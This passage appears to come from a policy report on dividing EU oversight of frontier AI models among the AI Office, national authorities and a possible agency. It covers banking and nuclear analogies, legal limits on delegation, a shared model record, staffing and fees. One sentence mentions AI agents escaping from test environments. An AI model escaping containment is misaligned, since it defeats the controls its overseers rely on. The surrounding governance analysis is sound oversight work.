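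Suppose the 60-day run from the earlier examples takes place in Finland, the developer is American, and an agent built on the model then causes the damage at the Porto hospital.

**If the AI Office did all the work**, one team would compare the developer's compute declaration with the data centre's records, test the model and read the hospital's report, so nobody would have to forward anything. But the Office would need new powers to demand records from the data centre, and it would have to deal with hospitals, power companies and software firms in 27 countries. The hospital would still have to report to Portuguese authorities under cybersecurity and data protection law.

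**With shared responsibility**, Finnish officials would check the data centre's electricity use, and Portuguese officials would interview the hospital's staff. Both would send their findings to the AI Office, which would test the model and decide whether its developer had broken the rules. This would make use of local knowledge and languages, but it would require a working authority in every country and a legal basis for passing energy records to the Office. It would not help monitor compute if the developer trained the model in Texas, where neither Finland nor the Commission can inspect data centres.

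Dividing the testing among national authorities as well would be wasteful. If each of the 27 member states hired five specialists in frontier models, that would take 135 people, almost as many as the whole AI Office employs. Gardhouse and colleagues already see the Commission and the member states competing for the same scarce experts.

**A separate agency** could bring the experts together and give them more independence from the Commission. In the Finnish case, it would do the same work as the AI Office in the central arrangement and need the same new powers over data centres. Unlike the AI Office, it might then have to hand its findings to the Commission for a decision.

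### What banking and nuclear inspections suggest

EU banking supervision is the best-developed example of shared work. Since 2014, the European Central Bank (ECB) has directly supervised the euro area's largest banks, now about 110, while national authorities supervise around 2,000 smaller ones under its oversight. A bank usually counts as large if its assets exceed 30 billion euros. The ECB can take over supervision of a smaller bank if it thinks this is necessary to keep standards consistent.

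A joint team of ECB and national staff supervises each large bank day to day. The national members know the bank and its home market. The ECB's coordinator usually comes from another country, which makes it harder for the bank to rely on friendly relations at home. Banks pay for this through annual fees totaling more than 600 million euros.

The AI Office could form similar teams. For the systems it supervises, it can already appoint investigators and auditors from national authorities, if those authorities agree. Lawmakers could extend this power to models. But national authorities would bring less to an AI team than to a banking team, because most frontier developers are American and no European authority has decades of experience supervising them. France's authority might know Mistral AI well, but few others have a developer of that size to supervise.

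Fees would be easier to copy. The amended Act lets the Office recover its costs from companies whose AI systems break the rules, but has no similar provision for models. If supervising models took 160 staff at an average total cost of 150,000 euros each, an invented but plausible figure, it would cost 24 million euros a year, or 1.6 million for each of 15 providers. The 100,000-chip run in the earlier permit example would cost about $144 million, so a fee of this size wouldn't deter a company that trains at the frontier. A smaller provider just above the compute threshold should pay much less.

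Nuclear safeguards are much more centralised. Under the Euratom Treaty of 1957, operators send records of their nuclear material to the Commission, which employs its own inspectors. A country can have its officials accompany the inspectors, as long as this doesn't delay the inspection. If inspectors are refused entry, the Commission can ask the President of the EU's Court of Justice for an order to enforce the inspection. Licensing and reactor safety remain mainly national responsibilities.

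This division would suit data centres in the EU, since inspectors from one body would count chips in the same way everywhere. It faces legal as well as technical obstacles. Euratom inspectors get their powers from a treaty that all member states ratified, but lawmakers would have to justify data centre inspections under the EU's ordinary power to regulate the internal market. That seems possible, since they have already granted inspection powers for AI systems, but the new rules would need similar safeguards.

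### How much could an agency decide?

The limits on an agency's powers go back to *Meroni*, a 1958 judgment. The High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the Commission, had let two private-law bodies run a scheme that evened out the price of scrap metal. Meroni, an Italian steel company, challenged a payment it was ordered to make under the scheme. The Court of Justice held that the High Authority could delegate only clearly defined executive powers whose use a court could check against objective criteria. Delegating wide discretion would let the delegate make policy in place of the institution that the treaty made responsible.

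The Court relaxed this somewhat in 2014. The United Kingdom had challenged the power of the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) to ban short selling, which is betting that a share price will fall. The Court upheld the power because the law specified when ESMA could use it, which factors it had to consider and whom it had to consult. An EU agency can therefore take binding decisions that involve some judgment, if lawmakers set tight enough conditions.

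The AI Office doesn't face this problem, because it belongs to the Commission. For a separate agency, the limit would depend on the decision:

- **Factual decisions** would be safe to delegate. An agency could establish that a provider notified the Commission 20 days late or left an incident out of a report.
- **Fines** are possible if the law sets out the offences and the amounts in detail. ESMA already fines credit rating agencies under rules of this kind.
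- **Classifying a model** below the compute threshold as a systemic risk would be harder, since the criteria leave more room for judgment. Lawmakers could make them more specific or leave the final decision to the Commission.
- **Withdrawing a popular model** from the EU market would be the most doubtful. Somebody has to weigh the danger against the damage to every business that uses the model, which is close to making economic policy.

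For the hardest decisions, lawmakers could copy the division of work in medicines law, where an agency makes recommendations and the Commission decides. If the agency had to publish its recommendation, the Commission could still depart from it but would have to do so openly.

Setting up an AI agency would take years. The Commission proposed an EU authority against money laundering in July 2021, and it will start supervising financial firms directly in January 2028, six and a half years later. On the same timetable, an AI agency proposed in January 2027 would take over supervision in July 2033. The Commission has to deal with AI agents that escape from test environments long before then, so a new agency can't replace investment in the AI Office.

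### One record for each model

However the work is divided, officials need a single place to look up what the EU knows about a model. Gardhouse and colleagues suggest pooling key information that companies already submit under the Act in the AI Office or another central body. The Office is the obvious choice because it already receives notifications, Model Reports and incident reports from model providers. Each record could be organised around the original pre-training run, so that it would cover later versions with different names. The table shows a suggested record.

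| Part of the record | Who supplies it | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of the model and products built on it | Providers of models and systems | All national authorities |
| Training compute and supporting evidence | Provider, data-centre authorities | AI Office; a summary for authorities that need it |
| Evaluation results | Provider, AI Office | AI Office; relevant results for authorities investigating a product |
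| Incidents and complaints | Providers, national authorities, the public | Authorities in the countries concerned, AI Office |

In the Porto case, a Portuguese official could look up the German company's agent, find the underlying model and see whether hospitals elsewhere had reported similar failures. With the record, the report would also go to the country where the harm occurred, even if the provider's legal representative was in another.

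Article 78 of the Act, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, limits what officials could do with the record. They must protect trade secrets and source code, and may request only data strictly necessary for their task. An authority investigating a recruitment tool could therefore see a model's discrimination tests, but would have no reason to see its hacking tests. The record should summarize the most sensitive files and state who holds the originals, because a single database of every developer's training methods and security weaknesses would attract spies.

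Authorities also have to delete data once they no longer need it, which could make it hard to recognise a pattern that develops over several years. The Office could reasonably keep the essential facts until the deadline for imposing a fine has passed, but would need a separate justification for keeping them longer.

Other restrictions depend on where the information came from. When the Office inspects an AI system, it can use what it learns only for the purposes of the AI Act, so it couldn't pass the material on for a tax case. Information from an investigation under the Digital Services Act can be used in an AI Act case only if the company agrees, according to the amendment's recitals. When police or migration authorities use certain high-risk systems, officials may have to consult the authority that supplied confidential information before disclosing it, and exchanges can't include sensitive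 operational data. Each entry in the record would therefore need a label naming the law it was collected under.

None of this has to delay an urgent warning, because Article 78 leaves the exchange of warnings unaffected. The article also allows the Commission and member states to share confidential information with regulatory authorities outside the EU that have signed a suitable confidentiality agreement. The UK's AI Security Institute would be a useful partner, but it is a research body, so lawyers might dispute whether it counts as a regulatory authority.

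### Staff and money

The AI Office had more than 140 employees in 2026, over 40 of them in its safety unit, according to a written answer by Henna Virkkunen to a member of the European Parliament (reported by Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Other counts of the unit are slightly lower. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives 36, and tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, drawing on Politico, gives 37. The difference could come from vacancies or from who counts as staff.

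The total also includes many people whose work isn't supervision, since the Office has units for research, robotics and beneficial uses of AI. The two units that enforce the Act had 71 people in total just before August 2026, and the Commission expected about 40 more posts to become available during 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) gives the impression that 38 additional people would start at once, but they were probably meant to fill these same posts.

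If the Commission fills all the posts and nobody leaves, the two units will have about 111 people by the end of 2027. If they then added 40 people a year, they would pass Pour Demain's target of 160 in 2029, a year early. But that target is for general-purpose models alone, and some of the units' staff work on chatbots, deepfakes and other AI systems. The experts who led the drafting of the Code of Practice asked for 100 people in the safety unit itself, which has about 40.

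Hiring has been difficult. The safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025, so the head of the whole Office ran it temporarily. In January 2026 the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse, an experienced EU official with a doctorate in neuroscience but, as tportal notes, no direct experience in AI safety. Gardhouse and colleagues blame slow procedures, pressure to balance nationalities and low pay. They compare basic salaries for senior technical staff:

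| Employer | Annual basic salary |
|---|---|
| EU AI Office | $52,000 to $109,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute | $126,000 to $175,000 |
| METR | $200,000 to $340,000 |
| Leading AI companies' European offices | $241,000 to $422,000, sometimes more |

The real gap is a little smaller than these figures suggest, because EU staff pay an EU tax on their salaries that is usually lower than the national income tax it replaces. Permanent posts also pay better than the contract posts the Office has advertised. In a separate competition for 240 AI specialists, which closed to applicants on 13 October 2026, salaries start at 8,911 euros, according to insider.gr's *Κομισιόν*. If that is a monthly figure, as is usual for EU posts, it comes to about 107,000 euros a year. But those specialists could go to any participating EU body, and candidates had to sit several tests after applying.

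Money for testing matters as much as salaries. The UK institute had a budget of about £66 million a year in 2025, roughly three times the 24 million euros that 160 supervisors would cost in the earlier example. It also has priority access to national supercomputers, while Gardhouse and colleagues find it unclear where the AI Office will get the computing power for its evaluations. The EU would need enough money to run long tests on several models at once, but it wouldn't need to match the institute's budget exactly, because the institute spends much of its money on research and has no power to fine anyone.

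The July 2026 amendment requires the EU to give the Office adequate resources, but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the Parliament and member states can still decide the amount each year. A fee from providers would be more predictable. Fines wouldn't help, because those under the new rules for AI systems go into the EU's general budget. That is sensible, since an office that kept its own fines would have a reason to impose more.

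### The case against centralisation

The Commission regulates frontier AI, but it also negotiates trade with the United States, where most frontier developers are based. The Trump administration could threaten tariffs to protect those developers. If one institution decides every case about a model, a foreign government needs to pressure only that institution.

The Commission also wants Europe to build more AI. AP describes the new enforcement staff as part of a strategy that combines regulation with economic ambition, and Virkkunen is responsible for both. Uuk notes that the AI Office reported on both its enforcement and its innovation work when it briefed the Advisory Forum in November 2026. Officials who hope a company will build a large data centre in Europe may be slow to open a case against it. They may also be tempted to treat a struggling European developer more gently than an American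 one.

Central enforcement also creates a single point of failure. If the Office overlooks a dangerous model, a national authority can't start its own case against the provider under the rules for AI models. In data protection, an authority that disagrees with how another authority is handling a cross-border case can object and bring in the rest.

But national authorities face the same pressures, often with less protection. A small country that hosts a technology company's European headquarters may depend on the company for jobs and tax revenue. France and Germany have already argued for a higher compute threshold to help their own companies. Dividing the decision among 27 authorities would also let developers look for the most lenient one and let foreign governments bargain with each separately.

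The Commission has fined large American companies for decades under competition law, despite complaints from Washington. According to AP, the EU imposed billions of euros in fines on large technology companies in the week before AI Act enforcement began. Trade tensions therefore don't prevent enforcement altogether, though politics may still influence the timing or size of fines.

The European Parliament did not resist the shift of power to the Office either. It adopted the July amendment by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The vote is only weak evidence of support for centralisation, because the same law also postponed the duties for high-risk systems and banned AI tools that produce sexual images of people without their consent.

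The conflict between promoting and policing AI is harder to dismiss, but addressing it doesn't require a new agency. The ECB has to keep banking supervision separate from monetary policy, with different staff and reporting lines. The Commission could do the same by moving the enforcement units out of the department that promotes AI. It already investigates competition cases in a different department from the one that runs industrial policy.

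Lawmakers could also make inaction more visible by extending the four-month rule to requests about models. The Office must give reasons if it declines a national authority's request to act on an AI system, but it has no such duty when the request concerns a model. Under the extended rule, the Commission would still decide whether to act, but it would have to explain a decision not to, at least to the authority that asked.
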